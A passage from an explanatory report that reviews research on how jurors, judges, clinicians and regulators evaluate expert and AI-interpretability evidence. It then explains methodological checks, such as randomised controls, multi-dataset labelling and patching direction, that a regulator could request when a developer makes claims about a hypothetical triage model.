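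Lawyers could help by pointing out flaws to the judge. Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) gave lawyers the same materials and asked what they would do if the other side offered this testimony. In *Making Science Clear in Court*, a review for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera reports that 95% of the lawyers would have asked the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the quality of the study behind it.

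Most of the lawyers said they routinely objected to experts who hurt their case, according to Austin. While 95% would object, only 5% of those gave the study's validity as a reason, and only half of that 5% named the right flaw. When the lawyers planned their cross-examination, they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones. A judge would therefore learn very little from their objections.

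Lawyers may also act differently in court than they say they would. In the court cases that Neal and colleagues sampled, lawyers challenged psychological tests only about 5% of the time. Objecting in a real case takes time and money, which lawyers in the experiment did not have to spend.

Almost two decades later, Chorn and Kovera (2019) studied two other problems in an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. They asked 111 judges and 95 lawyers to read about a psychologist who had given someone an intelligence test. In one version, the test was highly reliable, meaning that it gave consistent scores, and the psychologist had no expectation about the result. In another, she had an expectation that could have biased her. In the last, she had no expectation, but the test had low reliability. An interpretability method similarly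 has low reliability if it picks out different components each time staff run it.

Judges admitted the testimony at high rates in every version and did not rate the flawed versions lower. Lawyers gave the unreliable test lower ratings, but the psychologist's expectation did not lower their ratings, and neither problem affected whether they would ask the judge to exclude the evidence. The judges in 2000 excluded most of the evidence and those in 2019 admitted most of it, but their decisions did not depend on its quality in either experiment. The 2019 judges may have admitted more because an intelligence test looks more familiar to a judge than one researcher's study of suggestive material.

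Austin, who later published this research under the name Chorn, found that lawyers' ratings of the evidence were a poor guide to the questions they wrote for cross-examining the expert. They rated the unreliable test lower but did not ask about its unreliability. Some did ask about the psychologist's expectation, although lawyers as a group had not lowered their ratings for it.

### Jurors

In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave 248 people eligible for jury service a harassment case that included one of four versions of an expert's study. In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements and then met a female interviewer who did not know which they had seen. In the version with no control group, all the men saw sexualised advertisements. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest,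 so any difference between the groups might have come from the interviewer. In the version with experimenter bias, the interviewer knew what each man had seen. Jurors rated the study lower than the sound version when it lacked a control group, but not when it had either of the other two flaws.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found the same pattern with 223 people in southern California and a different trial. The jurors read a 16-page summary of a case in which a ten-year-old girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. A defence expert described his study of 200 children of her age. In the study, a medical student examined each child, and then an assistant posing as a nurse asked half of the children misleading questions about the examination and the other half neutral ones. In the confounded version, all the misleading questions concerned minor details, such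 as what the room looked like, and all the neutral ones concerned what the medical student did. If the children who were asked misleading questions made more mistakes, the reason might be that children remember minor details less well.

At the end, McAuliff and Duckworth checked what the jurors had taken in. Of those who read the confounded version, 86% correctly reported that only the children who got misleading questions were asked about minor details, and 90% of those who read the version with experimenter bias knew that the assistant had been told what results to expect. So most jurors had noticed the relevant fact but did not treat it as a fault. The triage regulator could likewise read and remember that the insured and uninsured records came from different hospitals without realising that this undermines the probe's result, and a longer report would not help her realise it.

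The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in ratings, so jurors may have rated the confounded and biased studies slightly lower without the experiment picking it up. Verdicts did not change with the quality of the research in either experiment.

Other experiments found that jurors noticed even less. McAuliff and Kovera (2008) found that only people who enjoy effortful thinking gave a lower rating to a study without a control group. In Levett and Kovera (2008), jurors rated such a study lower only if an opposing expert had criticised the method, and even that difference could have been chance. Chorn and Kovera also ran a simulated trial with 192 jurors, who did not distinguish good from poor versions of the intelligence test, even when a lawyer asked the expert about the problem.

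Researchers disagree about the 2009 experiment. Kovera's review counts it among those in which jurors failed to recognise the three flaws, while McAuliff and Duckworth report that its jurors did notice the missing control group. The safest summary seems to be that jurors sometimes notice a missing control group, and that none of these experiments found them noticing a confound or experimenter bias unaided. A confound is harder to notice because a juror has to think of another explanation that fits the same result, whereas she can notice a missing control group just by asking "compared with what?"

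### What people rely on instead

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between judging a message by its content and judging it by outward signs, such as the speaker's qualifications. People rely more on outward signs when they lack the ability or the motivation to assess the content.

One such sign is other scientists' approval. The lawyers in the 2002 experiment rated the harassment research as more reliable when they read that scientists generally accepted it, whether or not it was sound. Jurors rated published research higher in a 1999 experiment but not in the 2008 one. In McAuliff and Duckworth's trial, publication seemed to hurt the defendant's case, because jurors thought him more likely to be guilty if his expert had published the study that lacked a control group. The effect appeared on only one measure, so it may not be reliable.

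*The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) compared the effects of an expert's credentials and a satisfying explanation on jurors. Its three mock-jury experiments, with 1,853 people in total, used a murder case in which an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door came from the defendant. In the first experiment, the expert gave the same explanation to all jurors, but some read that he had a doctorate and others that he had only a bachelor's degree. Jurors thought the expert with the doctorate had more expertise, but they were not reliably more likely to convict.

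The jurors' satisfaction with the explanation predicted their verdicts better. Each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88 in the first experiment and by 1.53 in the second. If half the jurors at one level of satisfaction voted guilty, about 65% would at the next level up on the first estimate, and about 60% on the second.

These figures do not show that satisfaction caused the verdicts. The first two experiments did not vary the quality of the explanation, and jurors gave their verdict before rating it. Those who had just voted guilty may have rated the evidence more favorably because it supported their verdict. In the third experiment, Gittings and colleagues also varied how confident, clear and fluent the testimony was. Across all three experiments, satisfaction was the only factor that consistently predicted perceived expertise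 and, through it, verdicts.

Gittings and colleagues point out that jurors know how satisfied they are with an explanation even when they cannot tell whether it is correct. Mistaking satisfaction for correctness is a particular risk with mechanistic claims, which often take the form of a story. For example, the claim "The model detects the clinic's address, infers that the patient is uninsured, and lowers the score" is easy to follow and accounts for the result, whether or not the model does any of it.

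People may also assume that someone else has already checked the evidence. Austin cites an experiment by Schweitzer and Saks (2009) in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, perhaps because they assumed the judge had approved it. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges' rulings correlated with their beliefs about how well jurors evaluate evidence and how well cross-examination exposes flaws. Judges and jurors may therefore each be relying on the other to catch bad evidence. Similarly, a hospital board could buy the triage model because the regulator approved it, while the regulator approved it expecting the hospital to test it.

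The newest experiments examine features that researchers treat as signs of quality. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) ran four online studies with about 90 people each, two with lay people and two with holders of doctorates. Participants read several invented criminal cases in which a lawyer cited a study of memory to cast doubt on a witness, then rated the suspect's guilt and their own confidence in the study on 100-point scales.

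Lay people were more confident in studies with about 1,000 participants than in studies with about 10, by 68 points to 53 in one experiment and 65 to 54 in the other. Their average confidence was 60 whether or not a study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plan before collecting data, even though the lay people had read an explanation of the term and answered questions to show they understood it. Preregistration did not clearly affect people with doctorates either, but unlike lay people, they were more confident in replications, and in meta-analyses that combine many studies, than in a single new study.

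Older research found that people without instruction do not realise that small samples are more error-prone. Wiechert and colleagues' participants saw both sample sizes, one a hundred times the other, so the difference was hard to overlook. Sample size could still mislead the triage regulator. A developer that has run 50,000 patient records through its model has a large sample of patients but only one model, and it would need many models to measure a miss rate.

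None of these features changed how guilty people thought the suspect was. That may be partly reasonable, since even an excellent study of how leading questions distort memory cannot show that a particular witness was wrong. But it is also consistent with the behavior of the lawyers who rated an unreliable test lower and then asked nothing about it. A regulator could similarly note that a developer's analysis is weak, yet approve the model just as she would have if the analysis had been strong.

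### How far the results apply to a regulator

Most participants read a summary once, on their own, and could not question the expert. The triage regulator may have weeks, can send the developer questions, and can ask a statistician to read the report. She should do better than the participants if somebody involved knows what to look for. More time alone might not be enough, because many of McAuliff and Duckworth's jurors remembered the crucial fact but didn't see the fault.

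Judges have more time and help in real cases, but they still seldom mention error rates. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues surveyed federal judges in 1991 and 1998 about their most recent civil trial with expert witnesses (*Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, 2002). According to Austin, the share who had admitted the testimony fell from 75% to 59%, so judges seem to have become stricter after *Daubert*. In 1998, judges who had limited or excluded testimony were given a list of 15 possible reasons to tick. The most common were that the testimony was irrelevant (47%) and that the expert was unqualified (42%). Fewer than 2% ticked an unknown or excessive error rate.

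Using written summaries is probably a minor problem. McAuliff and Duckworth cite an experiment in which jurors responded to an eyewitness expert much the same way on paper as on video, and regulators work mainly from documents anyway.

The subject of the evidence could matter more. Nearly all of these experiments used psychological research, and most people can picture a child answering questions about a medical examination. Few can picture a model's activations, which should make flaws in an interpretability study harder to notice. But a former emergency physician knows that hospitals write their notes differently, so she might recognise that confound at once. These experiments did not test people on confounds from their own field.

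A developer's report may also disclose less than the summaries in the experiments, which stated plainly that there was no comparison group or that the assistant knew the expected result. The papers that Lin and Liu audited did not state their assumptions, and a developer may likewise not say how staff chose the records or who labelled the components. The regulator would then have to notice that this information was missing before she could judge whether it mattered, so her task is probably harder in this respect than the one in the experiments.

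Most of these experiments also come from a small group of researchers. Kovera or McAuliff took part in all of the experiments above on control groups, confounds and experimenter bias, and often reused their own materials. Wiechert and colleagues worked separately but tested other features. The evidence that people miss confounds and experimenter bias is therefore less independent than the number of papers suggests.

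Juries and hospital boards discuss evidence before they decide, but most of these experiments left out discussion. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, say researchers seldom study deliberation because it is expensive, twelve people are hard to assemble, and real juries deliberate in private. They doubt that discussion averages out individual biases, because members would have to be biased in opposite directions. If nobody on a hospital board knows what a confound is, the board will not find one by discussing the evidence. If each of twelve members had an independent 10% chance of noticing a confound, there would be about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that at least one would notice it, but that member would still have to convince the others.

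In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak, and then deliberated. Individual jurors were more likely to side with the stronger expert if cross-examination had exposed the flaws in the other's research. During deliberation, however, jurors who favoured the stronger expert were more likely to persuade their group when more of their comments about the experts concerned matters such as credentials rather than the research. A board member who has spotted a real flaw may therefore have to rely partly on the experts' reputations to persuade colleagues, though someone who has missed the flaw can argue in the same way.

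## How doctors and other users respond to explanations of AI models

No published study appears to have tested whether experts in other fields can tell a sound interpretability finding from an unsound one. Such a study would give doctors or bank examiners either a sound or a flawed version of a claim about a model's internals and compare their reactions, as psychologists did with jurors. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on explanations of AI and likewise found that it had not addressed whether non-experts can engage productively with mechanistic explanations.

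Researchers seldom test explanations of any kind on people. The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) is its main finding. The paper also warns that experts in the field where an explanation method is used can be badly overconfident about it if they helped to design it.

### The closest attempts

Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a language model's activations come closest to at each layer. Nine of the ten who finished the exercise found signs of something interesting, but they struggled to judge how significant it was. When the organisers asked for their view of interpretability techniques, several either gave none or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with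 the instructors.

Several students also said, without prompting, that they wanted a way to test whether the model used what the tool had revealed. They recognized that a property can be readable from a model without the model using it, though they couldn't run the test themselves.

Negative results may be harder for beginners to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues point out that researchers learn something when they patch an activation and the output doesn't change, but a beginner can't tell that result from one caused by a badly chosen input or a broken tool. The triage regulator has the same problem when she reads that an analysis found "no sign of insurance status".

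The team then built a browser tool for such experiments and compared it with an existing teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts. A knowledge test did not show that either tool taught more, or that the two taught equally well. The test covered how language models produce text, so even a clear result would not have shown whether people can spot a bad finding.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital doctors with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of written explanations for 50 patient episodes. One explanation in each pair came from a sparse autoencoder and the other from an older method that scores how much each input contributed to the output. Most of the doctors preferred the sparse autoencoder's reasoning about medical concepts in 39 pairs and the older method's in 4. They then saw the analyses behind the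 explanations and scored them for faithfulness, where 42 of the 50 pairs were ties.

A tie could mean that both explanations were faithful, that neither was, or that the doctors couldn't tell. The study compared two methods rather than a sound explanation and a flawed one, so its results can't show which of these is true.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Most research on professionals concerns a simpler kind of explanation, which marks the parts of an image or record that most influenced one output. This kind of explanation doesn't describe the steps inside the model, but readers similarly have to decide whether it gives them a reason to trust the result.

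In the best-known experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Some of the AI advice came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. That advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Other clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the biased model had supposedly relied on, which could have alerted them to the problem. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

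People with technical training can also misread explanations of AI models. Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two popular interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, and many trusted the charts too much. An overseer who asks the developer's data scientists whether an analysis is sound may therefore get a confident answer from people who have misread it.

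Newer studies have more mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a picture of the regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a reliable improvement over predictions alone. But the form of an explanation can matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the case at hand than with ones based on typical examples.

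*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes more generally from the clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. It also cites dermatology experiments in which explanations led lay people to follow AI too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Medical knowledge probably helped the physicians because they could use it to check the diagnosis itself. The triage regulator can check an urgency score in the same way, but not a claim about the activations that produced it.

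Evidence can mislead doctors even when they can check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

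In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who thought no source supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned physicians to see supportive sources, so the second set of questions may have been harder. Trusting an answer that appeared to have support was usually sensible, since the AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. But a physician who relies on apparent support will be most easily misled when a wrong answer comes with convincing evidence.

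Clinicians may not want an explanation of the model's internals. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), the developers of a system for predicting the risk of cerebral palsy assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how it worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its output with their own assessment. This is a good way to check a single prediction, but a model can agree with a doctor for the wrong reasons. The triage model could slightly lower patients' scores for being uninsured and still give most of those patients sensible scores.

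### Explanations that are partly wrong

The clinical experiments mostly varied whether the AI's advice was right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the explanation instead. They invented both the data and the AI's rule, so they knew exactly how accurate each explanation was.

Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw line charts that the simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band was supposed to mark that stretch. It overlapped the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

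| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between the top two groups could be due to chance, but at 70% overlap the explanation was nearly useless. Even with perfect explanations, most people could not say what the AI was doing.

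Participants' ratings of the explanations matched how well they predicted the AI only in the group given fully correct explanations. In the other groups, participants' sense that they understood the AI was a poor guide to whether they did. Baer and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but it fits the finding that jurors are swayed by how satisfying an explanation feels. The regulator therefore learns little about whether a developer's explanations are correct from a report that hospital staff found them clear.

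### What crowd workers can judge

Non-specialists already help to evaluate one kind of mechanistic claim. Researchers label neurons, the single units of a model's calculation, much as they label the components of a sparse autoencoder. They often pay online workers to judge the labels, usually by showing them the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a labelling method and tested it this way, with ten images per neuron and three workers per label. On average, the workers agreed with the labels.

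The strongest examples can make a poor label look good. Suppose a component of the triage model has the label "chest pain", and the ten records that activate it most strongly all mention chest pain. Every worker would approve the label. But the component might fail to activate on 400 of the other 500 records that mention chest pain, and activate moderately for uninsured patients without chest pain. The workers would see neither problem, and a search of the labels for "insurance" would miss this component. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) explains that the usual test measures only what share of the strongest examples fit the label.

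In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead showed workers a label and 15 images, and asked them to select the images that contained the thing named. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations, from the weakest to the strongest. A correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when there is no consistent relationship.

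Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron costs about $600. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no examples of something rare, such as a lizard. The researchers used another AI model to guess which images would be most informative, showed workers more of those, and corrected for their overrepresentation in the calculation. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small town and then give each of them less weight.

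The workers also made mistakes on about 23% of images. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate would select about 8 of them, but would also select about 228 images with no lizard. The researchers had three workers judge each image and combined their answers with the other AI model's guess. Together, the better sampling and this way of combining answers cut the study's estimated cost from about $90,000 to $2,160.

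The researchers tested five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image models. The best method averaged a correlation of about 0.21. CLIP-Dissect, whose labels workers had approved in the earlier test, averaged about 0.15. Workers' mistakes probably lower these figures, and the exact scores depend on how the researchers combine the answers. The best method averaged about 0.11 without the other AI model's guesses. Even the highest figure is much lower than the approval based on the strongest examples would suggest.

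It is uncertain whether the same holds for the triage model. *Beyond Top Activations* tested only image models, and notes that the strongest examples may describe a sparse autoencoder's components better than they describe ordinary neurons. It also warns that online workers may favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge, and suggests recruiting experts for the specialist labels.

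The regulator could use this approach without learning to read activations. She could ask for a sample of records that includes some that activate the component weakly or not at all, have physicians mark which records mention chest pain, and ask a statistician to compare their marks with the component's activations. The physicians would be answering a medical question, not judging the developer's finding. A high correlation would show that the label describes what activates the component, but it wouldn't show how the component affects the urgency score.

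### Irrelevant neuroscience

Psychologists have studied a similar problem with explanations of human behaviour. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of findings such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact that you know. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and "frontal lobe brain circuitry", which added nothing.

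Mentioning the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups still preferred good explanations to bad ones.

The effect has largely held up. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. Unlike Weisberg's team, they found no evidence that the neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations more than good ones. They also cite a review of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a small but reliable effect among lay people. But the effect did not appear in their own classroom experiment, where 887 students gave the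 highest ratings to the good explanation without neuroscience.

McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people saw more scientific merit in research that came with a brain image than in the same research with a bar chart or plain text, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate this. An irrelevant sentence about a model's internals would therefore probably mislead a regulator more than a colourful picture of them would.

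Nobody seems to have tested whether references to layers and activations have the same appeal as references to the brain. They might, because a study that Väth and colleagues cite found a similar preference in several sciences for explanations that refer to a more basic level, even when the reference is irrelevant. Suppose the triage developer writes, "The patient's score is low because component 4,812, which encodes low urgency, is active." Without the component, the explanation is only that the model gave a low urgency score because it rated the urgency as low.

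The comparison is limited because the neuroscience in these experiments was deliberately irrelevant, while information about a model's internals may be the evidence the regulator needs. She can't ignore it, but she can ask what the explanation would lose without it.

### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could adapt the juror experiments by giving emergency physicians a two-page report that concludes that the triage model uses insurance status. In the sound version, staff took the insured and uninsured records from the same hospitals, found that the score changed when they altered the insurance information inside the model, and ran a randomised control. Each flawed version would change one of these facts: the records come from different hospitals, staff only read the insurance information with a probe, or there is no randomised control.

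Each physician would read one version, and half would also get a short checklist. All of them would then say whether they accept the claim, accept it with limits or reject it, and why. At the end, they would answer factual questions about the report, such as where the records came from. As in McAuliff and Duckworth's experiment, these questions would help separate physicians who overlooked a fact from those who noticed it but did not see the problem.

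The checklist helps if it widens the gap between how often physicians accept the sound report and how often they accept a flawed one. Suppose 60% accept each version without the checklist. If 40% accept each version with it, the checklist has made them stricter but no better at judging evidence. If 60% still accept the sound report but only 40% accept the flawed one, it has helped them distinguish the two.

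Researchers would need about 190 physicians in each of four groups, or about 750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point improvement for a single flaw. That is more than Jabbour and colleagues recruited. Each physician could instead judge several reports, as the physicians did with questions in Chanda and colleagues' study, but comparing them might help physicians notice flaws that a real overseer, who sees only one report, would miss.

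Another group should receive no finding about the model's internals. Barez and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline for tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Here it would show whether a flawed finding leaves physicians worse off than no finding. The checklist should omit at least one planted flaw, because otherwise the experiment might show only that physicians can follow a list.

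The same design would work for bank examiners, with a credit model instead of the triage model and records from different branches instead of different hospitals. If physicians notice the difference in hospitals and examiners notice the difference in branches, but neither group notices the missing randomised control, then checklists for overseers should concentrate on technical flaws and leave the other flaws to the overseers' own expertise.

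## Checking whether a finding is an artefact of the method

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes a well-known false finding. The researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, the kind of machine Laken used to test Semrau. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. Then they searched 8,064 small blocks of the scan, called voxels, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. Sixteen voxels passed a common statistical test, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

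The salmon seemed to respond because the researchers had deliberately run thousands of tests without correcting for the number of tests. Each voxel had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, so testing 8,064 voxels should produce about eight false alarms. Neighbouring voxels also tend to rise and fall together, which makes false alarms look like active regions. When the researchers made the correction, no voxels passed. All the major software packages could make this correction, but many scientists did not use it. In a fuller article under the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of relevant studies in each of five journals had made the correction. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had.

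Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did something similar with BERT, an early language model. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned about language, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Then they searched its activations for sentiment, meaning whether a review was positive or negative. Several patterns of activation correlated with sentiment, and a probe predicted it better than guessing would.

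The correlations have the same cause as the salmon's response, and the same correction removes them. But the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still turns a given word into the same numbers every time, so its activations reveal roughly which words a review contains. The probe can then learn that "awful" usually appears in bad reviews, even though BERT itself hasn't learned this.

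In a larger test, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on the trained BERT and on 100 randomised copies. The trained model's probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do reliably better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. A researcher who compared the trained model's probes only with guessing would have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

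### Results that also appear in random networks

Researchers first used this kind of check widely on saliency maps, the highlighted images that clinicians saw in Jabbour's experiment. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a model's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output. This progressively destroys what the model learned, so a map that explains that learning should change. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without using a model. Two other methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed the check because their maps did change.

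A third group of methods produced maps that still looked right, with the outline of a bird clearly visible. But the numbers behind the maps had changed. Parts of the image that had counted for the answer now counted against it, and vice versa. A non-specialist comparing two such maps by eye could easily miss this, so she should ask for a numerical comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on data with shuffled labels. If a model trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

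Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and on randomised copies of those models. An AI model labelled a sample of components, then tried to identify which words activated each component from its label. In the larger models, labels for the randomised copies scored about as well as labels for the trained ones.

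The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave a word different random numbers each time it appeared. A network that has learned nothing therefore seems able to produce convincing labels, as long as it treats each word consistently.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not show. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which is a rough sign that they stood for something more abstract. In the randomised copies, components still responded to only one or a few words. Suppose the triage developer reports that 90% of its model's components have accurate labels. The label "chest pain" may be accurate for a component that responds only to the word "chest", but a randomised copy of the model could contain a component just like it.

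A randomised control checks whether a finding is an artefact of the method. Researchers can randomise everything to test whether training made any difference, or keep the trained numbers for individual words and randomise only the layers above them to test whether those layers added anything. A report should state which they did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that score each input's contribution, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand.

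### Labels that fit only the chosen examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of single neurons by reading the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions asked about the meaning of songs by artists such as Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. But its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie, out of something. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

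Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples, meaning the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, or random ones. Both found a pattern in the top examples for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. However, both also found patterns in the top examples for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so finding a pattern is not strong evidence that an individual neuron has a meaning. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

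Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how narrow each collection is. BERT also gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the ten sentences that score highest on almost any measure of its activations will tend to resemble one another. Annotators can also make mistakes.

The control is to repeat the labelling on several collections from different sources, and to label some random directions for comparison. If the triage developer labelled a component "chest pain" using records from a heart hospital, the regulator could ask for the component's top examples from a children's hospital and a rural clinic, and read them herself. She should also ask for records that activate the component weakly, since Oikarinen and colleagues showed how much a reader can miss by looking only at the strongest examples.

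### Information that is present but unused

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that probes can detect information that a model does not need for its task. The models in the study were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one set of models, the researchers kept only training examples with past-tense main verbs. Since the tense never varied, it could not help these models with their task.

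Probes could still identify tense from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for models trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Probe accuracy therefore gave almost no indication of whether tense had been useful.

Much of the information about tense was already in the numbers that represented each word at the start, which another system had learned from a large body of text. When the models trained on past-tense text started with random numbers for each word instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, which is still better than guessing. In a separate test, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of a set of meaningless strings. The models did not need the letter for their task, but a probe could still tell which strings contained it. Smaller models retained less of this irrelevant information, so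 a large model with spare capacity may be especially likely to carry information that it does not use.

The triage developer could copy this control by training a second model only on insured patients. Its training would not require it to distinguish insured from uninsured patients. If a probe could distinguish the two groups equally well in both models, its accuracy on the original model would not be evidence that the model uses the distinction. But training a second large model is expensive, so researchers more often move on to interventions.

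### Interventions that mislead

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates activation patching with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". The clean run uses this sentence, and the right answer is "Paris". The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", which should produce "Rome". The patched run uses the Colosseum sentence, but with one component's activations copied from the clean run.

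A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, known as a logit. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", so that D is high when the model favours Paris. Then:

patching score = [D(patched) − D(corrupted)] / [D(clean) − D(corrupted)]

D(clean), D(corrupted) and D(patched) are the values of D in the three runs. The bottom of the fraction is the difference that changing the landmark made to D, and the top is the part of that difference that the patch restored. A score of 0 means the patch left D unchanged, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For the triage model, D is the urgency score, so the patch that restored 8 of the 10 points in the earlier example has a patching score of 0.8. When D is nearly the same in the clean and corrupted runs, the formula divides by almost zero, and the result means little.

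The score also depends on how researchers corrupt the input. Some replace the Eiffel Tower with another landmark, while others add random noise to the numbers that represent it. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With noise, patching had a clear peak of influence around layer 16, which suggests that the model recalls facts there. With a different landmark, the peak was two to five times lower and no longer stood out. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise stops the model's parts from working normally. They recommend replacing words with similar ones, though they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory. In the triage case, staff should change "uninsured" to "insured" rather than add noise to it.

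The direction of the patch matters too. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The second test can mislead because a backup pathway may take over from the disrupted component, which is known as the hydra effect. A regulator who reads that removing a component "had no effect" should ask whether staff also patched in the other direction and whether they tried disabling several components together.

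Patching can also succeed for the wrong reason, because interventions often produce activations that would never occur on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) shows that this is sometimes harmless but can also activate hidden pathways that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. The output then changes as expected, and the researcher credits a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

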